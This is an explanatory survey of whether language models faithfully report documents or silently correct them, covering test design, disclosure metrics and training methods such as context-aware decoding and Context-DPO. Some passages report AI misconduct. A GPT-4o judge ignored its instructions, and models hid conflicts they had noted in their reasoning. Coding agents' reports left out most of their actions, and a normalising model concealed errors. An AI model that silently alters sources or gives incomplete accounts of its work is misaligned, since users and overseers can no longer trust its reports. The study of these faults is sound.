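### True statements that the source doesn't make

A summary involves many small answers, and each may be unsupported by the source, false, or both. Suppose the page about the bridge also says, correctly, that it carries a railway.

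| Statement in a summary | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge carries a railway. | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1793. | Yes | No |
| The bridge opened in 1974. | No | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1983. | No | No |

A faithful summary repeats the error in the second row. The third row is better for someone who wants to know about the bridge, but it misreports the page.

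Adding true information to a summary can do harm when the document is evidence of what somebody knew or said. Suppose a company's board approves a contract with a supplier that is under investigation, and the minutes don't mention the investigation. If a model has learned about it from the news and writes "the board approved the contract despite the investigation", the summary suggests that the directors discussed it. That could mislead a court that is trying to decide whether they knew about it.

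*MemoReason* offers indirect evidence on how often models add such facts. Some of its questions can't be answered from the document, so the model should decline. Tighidet and colleagues saw a hint that models decline less often when the document is about a real subject, as they might if they were supplying the missing fact from memory, but most of the differences were small and they went in both directions.

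Grounding benchmarks test for unsupported statements more directly. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, gives a model a long document and a request, and other language models judge whether the document supports the response. The benchmark covers ordinary summaries and answers, but it isn't designed to test documents that contradict what the model learned, so a high score doesn't show that a model would report what a document says when the document is wrong.

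A model used as a judge can also let its own knowledge override the document. Sun and colleagues describe a passage on toothache that recommends motor oil for the pain and sandpaper for the decay. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the evaluation prompt instructed it to rely on the reference answer and not to check facts. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). A judge that makes this mistake penalises summaries for repeating the source's errors.

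### Does following documents spread falsehoods?

The toothache passage also shows why some people object to literal reports. A model that repeats whatever a document says can pass on dangerous advice clearly and confidently, and anyone who can put a document in front of the model can influence its answers. Relying on memory gives some protection. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with something absurd, such as a person's name, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions it had seen in training.

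Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* that models should correct false information in a question before answering it. They found that false statements in a question lowered the accuracy of two small models by 30 to 60 percentage points, even when the models had the correct knowledge. Their method, DEDUCE, divides the question into factual claims and checks whether each is true and consistent with the others. The model then drafts a plan for correcting any errors, criticises it and finalises it before answering. Developers can prompt or train a model to do this. A response scores highest if it identifies the error, refutes it and answers the question correctly.

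This is good behaviour when the user holds the false belief, but a user who asks which country the passage names has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues tested models on errors in users' questions, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would still report what a document says when the document is wrong. Such a model might learn to correct any false statement, including one it should be quoting.

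The objection also assumes that the model is right and the document is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data would wrongly correct an accurate match report. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that documents in her group's experiments easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, but were less effective for facts that change often. Users need the opposite, since a document is most likely to be more accurate than the model when the facts have recently changed. She also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document, because real search results contain fewer conflicts.

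As with the digoxin letter, the model can usually meet both aims by attributing the claim to the document and adding a separate warning, as in "The leaflet recommends motor oil. That is dangerous, so don't try it." If the model is out of date, the reader still has the document's statement and can check which is right.

Current models often don't warn the user that a document contradicts what they learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models on questions that all of them could reliably answer without help. They then supplied a document that supported a wrong answer and asked for a choice with a short justification. The models usually chose the document's answer, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so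 users did not always see the conflicts that the models had noted.

The models were much less likely to accept passages from FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims often defy common sense. Professional-looking documents about psychology misled them most and drew the fewest warnings. Tests with absurd claims may therefore make models look better at spotting errors than they are. FaithEval was also built to reward answers that follow the passage, whereas Luo and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it follows the passage without comment.

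There are cases where a report with a warning isn't enough:

- The model may not recognise the error. Attribution still helps a little, because "the leaflet says" reminds the reader that the claim has a source to check.
- The model's own knowledge may be wrong. If it isn't sure, it should say "this differs from what I learned, which may be out of date" and not "this is false".
- The user may want a finished text and not a report. If a clinic asks for a patient leaflet based on a faulty document, a warning in the chat won't reach the patients. The model should raise the error first and keep the false advice out of the leaflet unless the clinic can show that it is correct.
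- Another program may drop the warning, in which case a person should check the conflict first.

Luo and colleagues also tried realistic writing tasks that ranged from personal notes to official leaflets. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 more often did the work, and when it did, it corrected errors at the highest rate. Either response can be sensible for a leaflet. But if the user had asked for a summary of the document, a refusal would be unhelpful, and a correction would need to be marked as the model's own.

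## Measuring fidelity and disclosure

How literally a model reports a document depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of document, so published results are only a rough guide to how a model will do on a particular job. A small test made from documents like the ones in that job is more informative and fairly easy to build.

### Building a test

The tester starts with a text whose exact wording is known and makes a copy with deliberate errors, listing each error's location, type, and original and altered forms. The tester then converts the altered copy to a page image or, to test question answering, puts it in the prompt as text.

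| Kind of error | Original text | Test page |
|---|---|---|
| Misprint that isn't a word | separate accounts | seperate accounts |
| Misprint that is another word | the trial began | the trail began |
| Odd name | Catherine Miller | Cathrine Millar |
| Wrong date | the 1969 Moon landing | the 1996 Moon landing |
| Grammar slip | the results were late | the results was late |
| Damaged spot | paid on Thursday | paid on Th, then a blot |

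The correct answer is the altered text, so a model that writes "trial" for the printed "trail" has made an error. For the damaged spot, the correct answer is "Th" and a marked gap.

A test should include several kinds of error because a model may copy one kind faithfully and correct another. It should also include text with different degrees of damage. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and similar documents, and sorted the characters into three groups: legible, partly hidden but still readable to a person, and unreadable. A model should transcribe the first two groups and leave out the third. Without the middle group, a model could do well by refusing to read anything blurred.

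Each altered page needs a matching copy with the original wording. If a model writes "trial" for both versions, its answer didn't depend on which word was printed. If it misreads the word on both pages, the cause is probably hard-to-read print rather than the planted error.

One or two errors per page is a realistic number for most documents. A page with dozens, like those in FaithC4, may affect a model differently from a page with only one. Testers should also check the finished pages before the test, since a word processor may have autocorrected some of the errors.

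### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are easy to make, and the tester knows where they are. But Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that computer-generated pages lack much of the noise and varied layout of real scans. Artificial errors can also have different effects from real ones. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) took software transcriptions of 373 Greek papyri and made artificial versions with the same character error rates. A program that sorts papyri by document type scored 0.82 out of 1 on the real transcriptions and 0.50 on the artificial ones. Repushko and Chepel think this is because real errors come in runs and leave more of the text intact.

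Natural errors are more realistic, but somebody has to find and label them. For *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues, 2024), a transcription agency transcribed 85 hours of English spoken by Swiss schoolchildren and tagged 14,396 words containing a mistake. The recordings include sentences such as "What do you favourite food?", which a tester might not think to invent.

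A sensible compromise is to use a large planted set and a smaller natural one. If two models rank differently on the two sets, the natural set is the better guide, as long as it is large enough to show a real difference.

### Known texts and corrected references

A model may have memorised a famous text, so a misprint planted in *Henry V* tests its memory of the play as well as its general expectations about English. The result is useful to someone transcribing early editions of Shakespeare but misleading to someone transcribing invoices. Lee and colleagues took the FaithC4 passages from a public collection of web pages, so some of the rewriting they found may come from memory. Unpublished text, like that in Levchenko's test, avoids this problem. Testers should also keep the test private, because a published test can end up in later models' training data.

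The reference text may itself be wrong, as the PDF's stored text was in the DAISY Consortium's test. If the reference is a published edition, its editor may have silently corrected misprints, and a faithful transcription then loses points for keeping them.

Reference transcripts made by correcting a machine's output can keep errors that the corrector missed. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) made reference transcripts of Spanish lessons by correcting Zoom's automatic captions. To check them, other annotators transcribed a small part of the audio without seeing any machine output, and their transcripts closely matched the corrected captions.

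Questions about documents need an equally careful answer key. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) warns that a key written by a model can contain the same errors as the model being tested, so those errors are marked correct. In that study, a person read every document and recorded the answer and a supporting quotation. A check still found problems with 36 of the 470 items. In most of them, the quotation came from a part of the document that the model hadn't received.

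### How the worse copy can get the better score

Suppose two systems transcribe 10,000 words that contain 50 planted misprints. System A repairs 40 of the misprints and makes 10 errors elsewhere. System B repairs 2 and makes 60 visible misreadings elsewhere, such as "tbe" for "the".

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 50 | 62 |
| Word error rate | 0.50% | 0.62% |
| Misprints preserved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
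| Word error rate against a corrected reference | 0.20% | 1.08% |

System A has the lower word error rate, but it has removed four-fifths of the misprints that a proofreader or a historian of spelling would be looking for. The last row shows the scores against a reference that has already been corrected. System A then loses points only for its 10 other errors and the 10 misprints it kept, and appears more than five times as accurate as B.

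Michot and colleagues found a real case of this in speech recognition. Whisper Large, OpenAI's general speech recogniser, had the lowest word error rate of the eight systems they compared, at 25%, but it failed to preserve 47% of the children's mistakes. A smaller model they had trained on children's speech had a word error rate of 30% and failed to preserve 38% of the mistakes.

To get the second figure, they looked only at the words tagged as mistakes and computed

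share of mistakes lost = (tagged words substituted + tagged words deleted) / all tagged words

In an example from Michot and colleagues, a child said "it's a very nice of the beach" and "tell me about you favorite TV-show". The annotators tagged "a", "of" and "you" as errors. Whisper kept "a" but dropped "of" and changed "you" to "your", so it lost two of the three errors. The researchers call this measure an error preservation rate, although a lower value is better.

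The formula doesn't distinguish between a mistake the system repaired and one it misheard. It also ignores added words, so a system that turned "I went school" into "I went to school" might lose no points.

### Separate scores for separate faults

A fuller test reports at least four scores.

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Preservation rate | Planted errors copied exactly / all planted errors |
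| Rewriting rate | Planted errors replaced with a plausible form / all planted errors |
| Invention rate | Output words with no counterpart on the page / all output words |
| Omission rate | Words on the page missing from the output / all words on the page |

The preservation and rewriting rates may not add up to 100%, because a system can also misread or skip a planted error. If the page has "seperate", then "separate" is a rewrite and "sepcrate" is a misreading. So a low rewriting rate alone doesn't prove fidelity. *When Low CER is Not Enough* makes this point about docTR, which didn't appear to correct spelling but still misread some of the words.

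The tester should count the unreadable gaps that the model filled without marking them. The tester should also count the words that the model changed in unaltered parts of the document, and list plausible replacements, such as "merely" for "rigorously", separately from obvious slips.

Errors in names, numbers and negations deserve extra weight. Li and Ray (2026), in *MU-BENCH*, tested six speech-recognition services on phone calls to an AI banking agent. When callers gave details such as names, dates and account numbers, the services had a lower word error rate than on other speech (15.0% against 18.7%), but a larger share of utterances contained a significant error (28.6% against 17.0%). Part of the gap in significant errors arises because Li and Ray count any misspelling in such details as significant, which is reasonable for a bank, where one wrong digit can send money to the wrong account.

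The choice of weight can decide which system scores better. Suppose 8 of system A's 50 errors affect a name, number or negation, and only 3 of system B's 62 do. If each of those errors counts as much as w ordinary ones, A's total is 8w + 42 and B's is 3w + 59, so A's total is lower only if w is below 3.4. Since any weight is partly arbitrary, the tester should also publish the unweighted counts of both kinds of error.

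The list should also include words that express doubt, because a check on numbers alone would miss a change from "may reduce" to "reduces". *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model rewrote 28 whole research papers, and none of the rewrites passed the checks for unchanged content. The failures included altered hedges and confusion between what researchers had intended to do and what they had done.

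### Precision and recall for disclosure

A model that corrects a text can still give an honest report if it marks the corrections. Two standard measures show how well it does this:

- *Recall* is the share of the model's changes that it marked.
- *Precision* is the share of its marks that fall on real changes.

Suppose system A made 40 repairs and placed 30 marks to show where it made them. Of these marks, 24 are on repairs and 6 are on words it copied correctly. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. The 16 unmarked repairs are silent corrections.

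System A made 10 other errors and marked none of them. If those count as changes, recall falls from 24/40 (60%) to 24/50 (48%). The first figure is better for judging whether the model disclosed its repairs, and the second for judging how far a reader can trust an unmarked word.

Both measures need to be read alongside the number of silent changes. A system that marked every word would have perfect recall, but its marks would be useless. System B made only 2 repairs. If it marked neither, its recall is 0%, but it leaves only 2 silent corrections in 10,000 words, compared with 16 for System A.

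A mark showing restored text must also be in the right place. Borkar and Smith (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a handwriting model to put square brackets around letters it had restored. For a line with a gap in the word "house", the model wrote "round a [] doll's house". A scorer who only counted brackets would have given this full credit, even though the brackets were not around the restored letters in "house".

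The best marks give the page's own spelling, so the reader can undo the change. If 18 of system A's 24 correct marks do this, the reader can recover 18 of the 40 altered words, or 45%. The tester can measure this by reversing every marked change and comparing the result with the page.

The tester should decide in advance what counts as one change. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of AI companies' safety policies with the companies' own accounts of what they changed. In one of its analyses, a whole section counts as announced if the company announced any change in it. Under that rule, a model that made five corrections in a paragraph and marked only one would get credit for all five. Requiring a mark for each change is safer for names and numbers.

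### Checking stated confidence

If a model attaches a confidence to each proposal, the tester can check whether those confidences are *calibrated*, meaning that proposals given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The tester must already know what belongs in the gaps, for example because letters on the page were deliberately hidden. The following results are invented.

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Right | Share right |
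|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 75% | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| 50% | 50 | 26 | 52% |

The model is too confident in the top row, where readers are least likely to check. To get a single figure, the tester can average the differences between stated confidence and share right, weighted by the number of proposals:

(200 × 10 + 50 × 1 + 50 × 2) / 300 ≈ 7 percentage points

This average is called the expected calibration error. A model that gives every proposal 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an error of zero, but a reader can't use its confidence figures to tell which proposals to check.

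The tester should therefore also measure how well low confidence predicts errors. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) did this for a model that reads Old Nepali manuscripts, flagging tokens for which the model's second choice was nearly as probable as its first. About 36% of the flagged tokens were wrong, and checking only those tokens would have caught only about 26% of all the errors.

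### How scoring can hide the fault

Most scoring programs normalise both texts before comparing them, for instance by removing punctuation and capitals. This keeps trivial differences from dominating the score, but it also hides any silent corrections of the same kind. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) includes a score calculated after stripping the Arabic marks for short vowels and similar details from both texts, so that score can't show whether a model added or dropped them. Repushko and Chepel removed editorial brackets and restorations from their reference texts because they were testing only the recognition of surviving letters, but a test of disclosure has to keep the brackets. Where normalisation is useful, testers can publish scores with and without it, as FineBooks does for the long s.

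Normalisation by a language model is riskier. Li and Ray needed a way to treat "52" and "five two" as equal when the caller had said "five two", but not when the caller had said "fifty-two". They gave GPT-6 Astra the correct transcript and asked it to put each service's output into the same style. In the transcripts that people had also rated, it replaced 12 of the 263 significant errors (4.6%) with the correct text, so the scorer could not detect them. When the model normalised each text without access to the other, it still hid 8 errors and also introduced differences between texts that people considered equivalent.

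Li and Ray accept this loss because the ranking of the services didn't change and no service's error rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. That tradeoff is reasonable for comparing phone services but poor for testing silent correction, where the normalising model might repair the same words as the model under test.

A model used as a judge can have the same expectations. Li and Ray's judge missed about a quarter of the errors that people rated as significant, and two smaller models missed about 40%. Li and Ray also instructed their judge to treat a change of wording as minor if the meaning stayed the same. By that standard, "them" for "theme" would probably be a minor error or none at all. Tests with planted errors don't need a judge, because a simple program can check whether the exact altered form appears in the right place. Judges are more useful for free-form answers, and people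 should check a sample of their verdicts.

Leaving out failed pages can also make a system look better than it is. Lee and colleagues calculated the added word error only from pages that a model had processed successfully in every version. This kept refusals and endless repetitions from obscuring the effect of the altered words, but it also means that Gemini-3-Flash's very good English result covers 456 of the 500 pages. A user with 500 pages would still need the other 44, so testers should report failed pages separately.

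The scorer also needs to be tested. The tester can add silent corrections to a perfect transcription and count how many the scorer reports. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar check on a program that looked for the source of each number in papers written by AI agents. The researchers gave the program numbers they knew were wrong, and it matched 88% of them to something in the experimental records. A stricter version accepted only 1.3%.

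### How many trials are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a model rewrites a planted error with probability p, the chance that it copies all of n independent errors correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A model that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. A good shortcut for calculating this figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

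| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The first two rows come from *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, in which a researcher checked sets of 20 and 59 edits and found none invalid. In an archive with 5,000 misprints, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 50 silent corrections.

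The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred copies of one misprint, or 300 runs on one page, are not 300 independent trials, because a system may make the same choice every time. Errors on the same page can also be correlated. Kellert and colleagues allowed for similar dependence by treating each lesson, rather than each word, as a unit when they estimated uncertainty. Their best adapted model had a word error rate of 16.4%, but with only seven lessons, the 95% interval ran from 13.5% to 20.4%.

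Fifty misprints are plenty to distinguish a preservation rate of 20% from one of 96%. A tester would need about 280 misprints per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 96%, if the two systems get different misprints. Each category that matters needs enough cases of its own, because a tester can learn little about names from 300 trials if only 10 of them involve names.

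### What existing benchmarks leave out

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to fully test whether models disclose the changes they make when transcribing, though several test part of this. A full test would give a model pages with known errors and unreadable gaps, let it correct and restore the text, and score whether it marked every change.

A test by He and colleagues checks whether a model refrains from guessing at unreadable characters. But the expected output replaces those characters with a space, which a reader could mistake for an ordinary space between words. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) tests whether models can find and correct spelling errors in images when asked to. A model that can find errors on request may still correct them silently while transcribing.

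*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReFInE, the closest test for answers to questions. The model must cite the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and label each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. Scores combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5 scored 17.9. Models generally did much worse on inferences than on quotations.

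These scores don't isolate disclosure. A model gets credit for a link only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the reference, so a model that labels an inference as one but cites a different sentence gets no credit for that link. A model also loses credit if its answer differs too much from the reference answer, which may partly explain GPT-5's low score. The labels cover inferences from the documents, not facts that a model adds from memory. Grounding benchmarks can detect those additions but don't reward a model for disclosing them.

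Research on AI agents has similar gaps. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that even the best models tested had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing, but it doesn't measure whether the models disclosed the damage. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, come closer to measuring disclosure. They compared coding agents' reports with logs of 5,851 sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. But a good report can leave out most routine actions, whereas a model asked for a literal transcription should disclose every change it makes to the wording.

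Scholarly editions already contain many marked restorations, but they are hard to turn into a test. In *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026), fewer than 4% of the machine transcriptions of printed editions contain square brackets, which leaves few cases to score. The brackets also change meaning between volumes. They usually enclose letters supplied by the editor, but in one volume they enclose letters the engraver left out or abbreviated. Planted gaps avoid both problems, because the tester chooses how many there are and tells the model what each mark means.

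## Training models to keep to the source and declare inferences

Lee and colleagues found that instructing a model not to correct anything reduces rewriting but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can also retrain the model or change how it selects words, if they have the necessary access. Most of these methods were designed for related problems, such as answering questions from search results, so a method can do well on its original task and still work poorly for literal reports.

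### Why ordinary training favours the likely word

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. Suppose a model's reference transcriptions contain "enable them to" 999 times and the misprint "enable theme to" once. A model that ignores the end of the word is right 999 times in 1,000, so training does very little to make it read the ending. Experiments have shown that models pick up expectations this way, including the character recogniser trained on Dickens and Scott, which had not been given a language model.

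Tidied reference transcriptions should make this worse. If a transcriber has corrected "theme", training penalises the model for copying the page. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on mixtures of verbatim transcripts, which kept every "um", repeated word and broken-off start, and tidied transcripts, which left them out. When 15–85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the recogniser sometimes wrote the hesitations and sometimes dropped them. When 10% were verbatim, it scored 2 out of 100 at finding them, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

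Whether the same thing happens with page transcription is less certain. Levchenko's explanation of modernised Russian spelling assumes that it does, but remains unproven.

Another conjecture is that human raters add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and a rater who doesn't check the transcriptions against the page may well prefer the one without misprints. This is plausible, but showing it would take an experiment with raters.

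Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest more broadly, in *Context-DPO*, that more refined training makes models more confident in what they have learned. When they asked models questions about altered passages, GPT-4o had a memorization ratio of 82.5%, against 29.4% for the much smaller Llama 2 7B. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the trend doesn't seem to have lasted, since most models in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test nearly always followed the document.

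### Subtracting what the model expected anyway

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the model as it is and changes how software picks each token. The software runs the model twice, with the document and without it, and combines the two sets of scores:

new score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the software converts into probabilities. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a = 0.5 and the model is choosing between the document's answer and the one it learned in training.

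| Answer | With the document | Without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document's | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| The remembered one | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

The remembered answer scores higher under ordinary decoding, 2.5 to 2.0, but lower after the adjustment. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the document's answer would rise from 38% to 68%. The document raised the score of its own answer and slightly lowered the other, and the formula amplifies both changes. In this example, any value of a above 0.2 would give the document's answer the higher score.

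*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on passages with a swapped fact. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. Another test asked models to finish "Better late than" with the word "early", but they often wrote "never". LLaMA-30B's score on such tasks rose from 25.8% to 50.6% with the adjustment. The gain on the swapped facts was much smaller for FLAN-T5 11B, from 73.0% to 77.1%. That model had already been trained to follow instructions.

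The method did worse in later tests. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it with a = 1 to ordinary questions whose documents were correct. Llama 3 8B's share of exactly right answers fell from 31.6% to 14.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 60.4% to 21.9%. Llama tended to keep writing after the answer. Qwen often stopped too early, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores.

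These failures arise because the formula changes the score of every token, including the one that ends the answer. Suppose that after "Alexander" the word "Fleming" scores 6.0 both with and without the document, because the model learned the name well in training. The end token scores 4.0 with the document and 1.0 without it. With a = 1, "Fleming" stays at 6.0 and the end token rises to 7.0, so the answer stops after "Alexander". These invented numbers show how the method can drop a word even when the document and the model's training both support it.

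Llama lost some points because of the scoring method. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a correct sentence about Sudan from the passage instead of answering "Sudan", and exact-match scoring counts that as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative that compares how confident the model is in its top choice with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the method gives the document more influence. Otherwise, it shifts back towards the model's memory. On false documents, this raised the share of true answers from about 1–5% to 16–33%. That helps someone who wants the fact but is wrong for a literal report, because a model asked what a passage gives as the capital of France should answer "Lyon" if that is what the passage says.

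Context-aware decoding also can't make a model report that text is unreadable. If someone applied it to page images, a word hidden by a blot would have about the same score, s, with the image as without it. The formula would then give (1 + a)s − as = s, leaving the model's guess unchanged. The method also needs the model's scores for every token, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

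### Rewarding faithful answers over stubborn ones

Developers can also train a model to prefer the document. For Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues wrote passages about real people and places, then replaced some of the facts. One passage calls the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. The question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. Each question comes with a "faithful" answer based on the passage, in this case Komšić, and a "stubborn" answer based on the real facts, in this case Charles III.

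They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(faithful) / P₀(faithful)) − log(P(stubborn) / P₀(stubborn))])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

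The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer when one fact had changed. The second column gives the results for a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to follow it.

| Model | Original | Opinion prompt | Trained on faithful answers only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
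| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Training on pairs had by far the largest effect. Training on the faithful answers alone did almost nothing, possibly because they include no examples of what to avoid. But plain fine-tuning worked well in other studies, so the training settings may partly explain its failure here.

The scoring has a more serious flaw for anyone who wants literal reports. An answer counts as faithful only if it doesn't mention the real answer or deny the passage's answer. "The passage says Komšić, but that is wrong" would fail, although it is the most useful reply. The preferred answers in the training pairs also state the false conclusion without attributing it to the passage.

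Different preference pairs could fix this. The preferred answer could begin "According to the passage", and the rejected answers could include the silent correction and the unattributed falsehood. For a page with the misprint "enable theme", the preferred transcription would keep the misprint, and the rejected one would correct it to "enable them". The training set would also need correctly printed pages, with the preference reversed, or the model might learn to add misprints. Bi and colleagues didn't train on pairs like these, so their results don't show how well such training would work.

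Another approach stores each document in the model's weights. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that train a small add-on for each document, using rewritten versions of it and questions about it. This made answers more faithful to the document when it contradicted what the model had already learned. But the add-on compresses the text and can lose fine detail, so it is unsuitable for literal reports unless the model also has the document. Using the add-on and the document together gave the best results overall.

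### A switch between verbatim and tidied speech

If mixed transcripts don't show a model which style to produce, developers can label the style. During training, Wagner and colleagues put special tokens called mode tags in front of each transcript. The same recording appears sometimes with the verbatim tags and an exact transcript, and sometimes with the tidied tags and a clean one. After training, the user chooses the style by choosing the tags. In the experiment with mixed transcripts, the tagged recogniser scored around 80 out of 100 for hesitations at every mixture, including the one where the untagged recogniser scored 2.

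The next table uses the same score for fillers, repetitions, cut-off words and sounds such as laughter. The additional training for these versions included no verbatim German transcripts.

| Version of Whisper | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10 |
| Only the new tokens trained | 53 | 79 |
| Text-producing half also trained, with tags | 91 | 94 |
| The same model without tags | 81 | 60 |

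In the second row, Wagner and colleagues left Whisper's existing weights unchanged and trained only 27 new tokens, yet the German score rose from 10 to 79. They conclude that Whisper could already detect hesitations but gave users no way to ask for them. That seems mostly right, though the new tokens also included symbols for sounds like laughter, which the original Whisper never produced. The German test also used only 202 recordings, in which the speakers' hesitations were planned.

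The tags also solve a problem with incomplete labels. Some collections of transcripts mark every "um" but no coughs, so training on them without tags penalises a model for correctly transcribing a cough. Separate tags for hesitations and for sounds indicate which of them each transcript covers.

Something similar could work for documents. Developers could tag editions as diplomatic, lightly normalised or modernised and train on all of them. They then wouldn't have to discard the modernised editions, and the model would be less likely to learn to modernise everything. They could also tag editions that mark gaps, so that the model doesn't learn to treat damaged pages as complete.

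Wagner and colleagues trained their speech recogniser to help produce exact transcriptions because these are scarce. Given a recording and a tidied transcript, it restores the hesitations. In a test on rare words, it reproduced 96% of those words, compared with 7% from the sound alone. A similar tool for books might produce an exact transcription from a modernised edition and a scan of the original. It would have to avoid copying the edition's unmarked corrections, which is harder than adding missing hesitations.

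### Two models with one architecture

Yorùbá, a West African language, uses accents and dots under letters to distinguish words. Without these marks, "igba" could mean a calabash, a period of time, a garden egg or two hundred. People often leave the marks out when typing. Software can restore them by inferring them from context, but it should copy the letters exactly.

In *Yo-ByT5*, Gali and Muhammad (2026) compared seven models on this task. For each model, they counted the errors that replaced, dropped or added a word, and the errors that involved only the marks.

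| Model | Wrong marks | Wrong words | Share of errors that changed the underlying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 10.1% | 14.9% | 0.84% |
| mT5-base | 10.3% | 14.5% | 26.4% |
| ByT5-small menyo | 40.9% | 45.0% | 59.8% |

Yo-ByT5 and ByT5-small menyo have the same architecture and number of parameters. Both process text byte by byte, which should make copying easy, but only Yo-ByT5 copied reliably. Gali and Muhammad attribute the difference to the training data and procedure. Yo-ByT5 was trained on about 46,000 sentences, 78% of them from the Bible, in two rounds. The comparison shows that training matters a great deal, but no experiment separates the effects of the data from those of the procedure.

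The last column gives shares of errors, so multiplying it by the word error rate shows roughly how often each model changed the text. Yo-ByT5 changed about one word in 800, mT5-base one in 26, and ByT5-small menyo more than one in four. Yo-ByT5 and mT5-base are almost equally accurate by the usual measures, so a developer who looked only at those measures would miss a thirtyfold difference in how often they changed the text.

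Gali and Muhammad also tested gpt-oss-120b, a general model with about 400 times as many parameters as Yo-ByT5. It kept the underlying text intact in 53.4% of sentences under 60 characters, but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. They describe this as a sharp fall in fidelity, but the model's error rate per character may be no higher in long sentences, which give it more chances to change something. At a constant error rate, a model that keeps 53.4% of short sentences intact would keep about 3% of sentences five to six times as long.

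A program can check this kind of copying exactly by stripping the marks from the output and comparing the remaining letters with the input. Developers could use the same comparison as a reward during training.

### Rewards for leaving out hidden letters

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Using this method, He and colleagues trained a vision-language model to leave out letters it can't see. Their test, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, with another 2,000 examples for training.

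The researchers took some images from existing collections of receipts and other documents, and made 200 fictional cards and forms. Software located the characters in the answer, then blurred or covered some of them. To label what was still visible, the researchers cut out each damaged character and showed it on its own to several vision-language models. A model that saw the whole word might have labeled a letter as visible when it had only guessed it.

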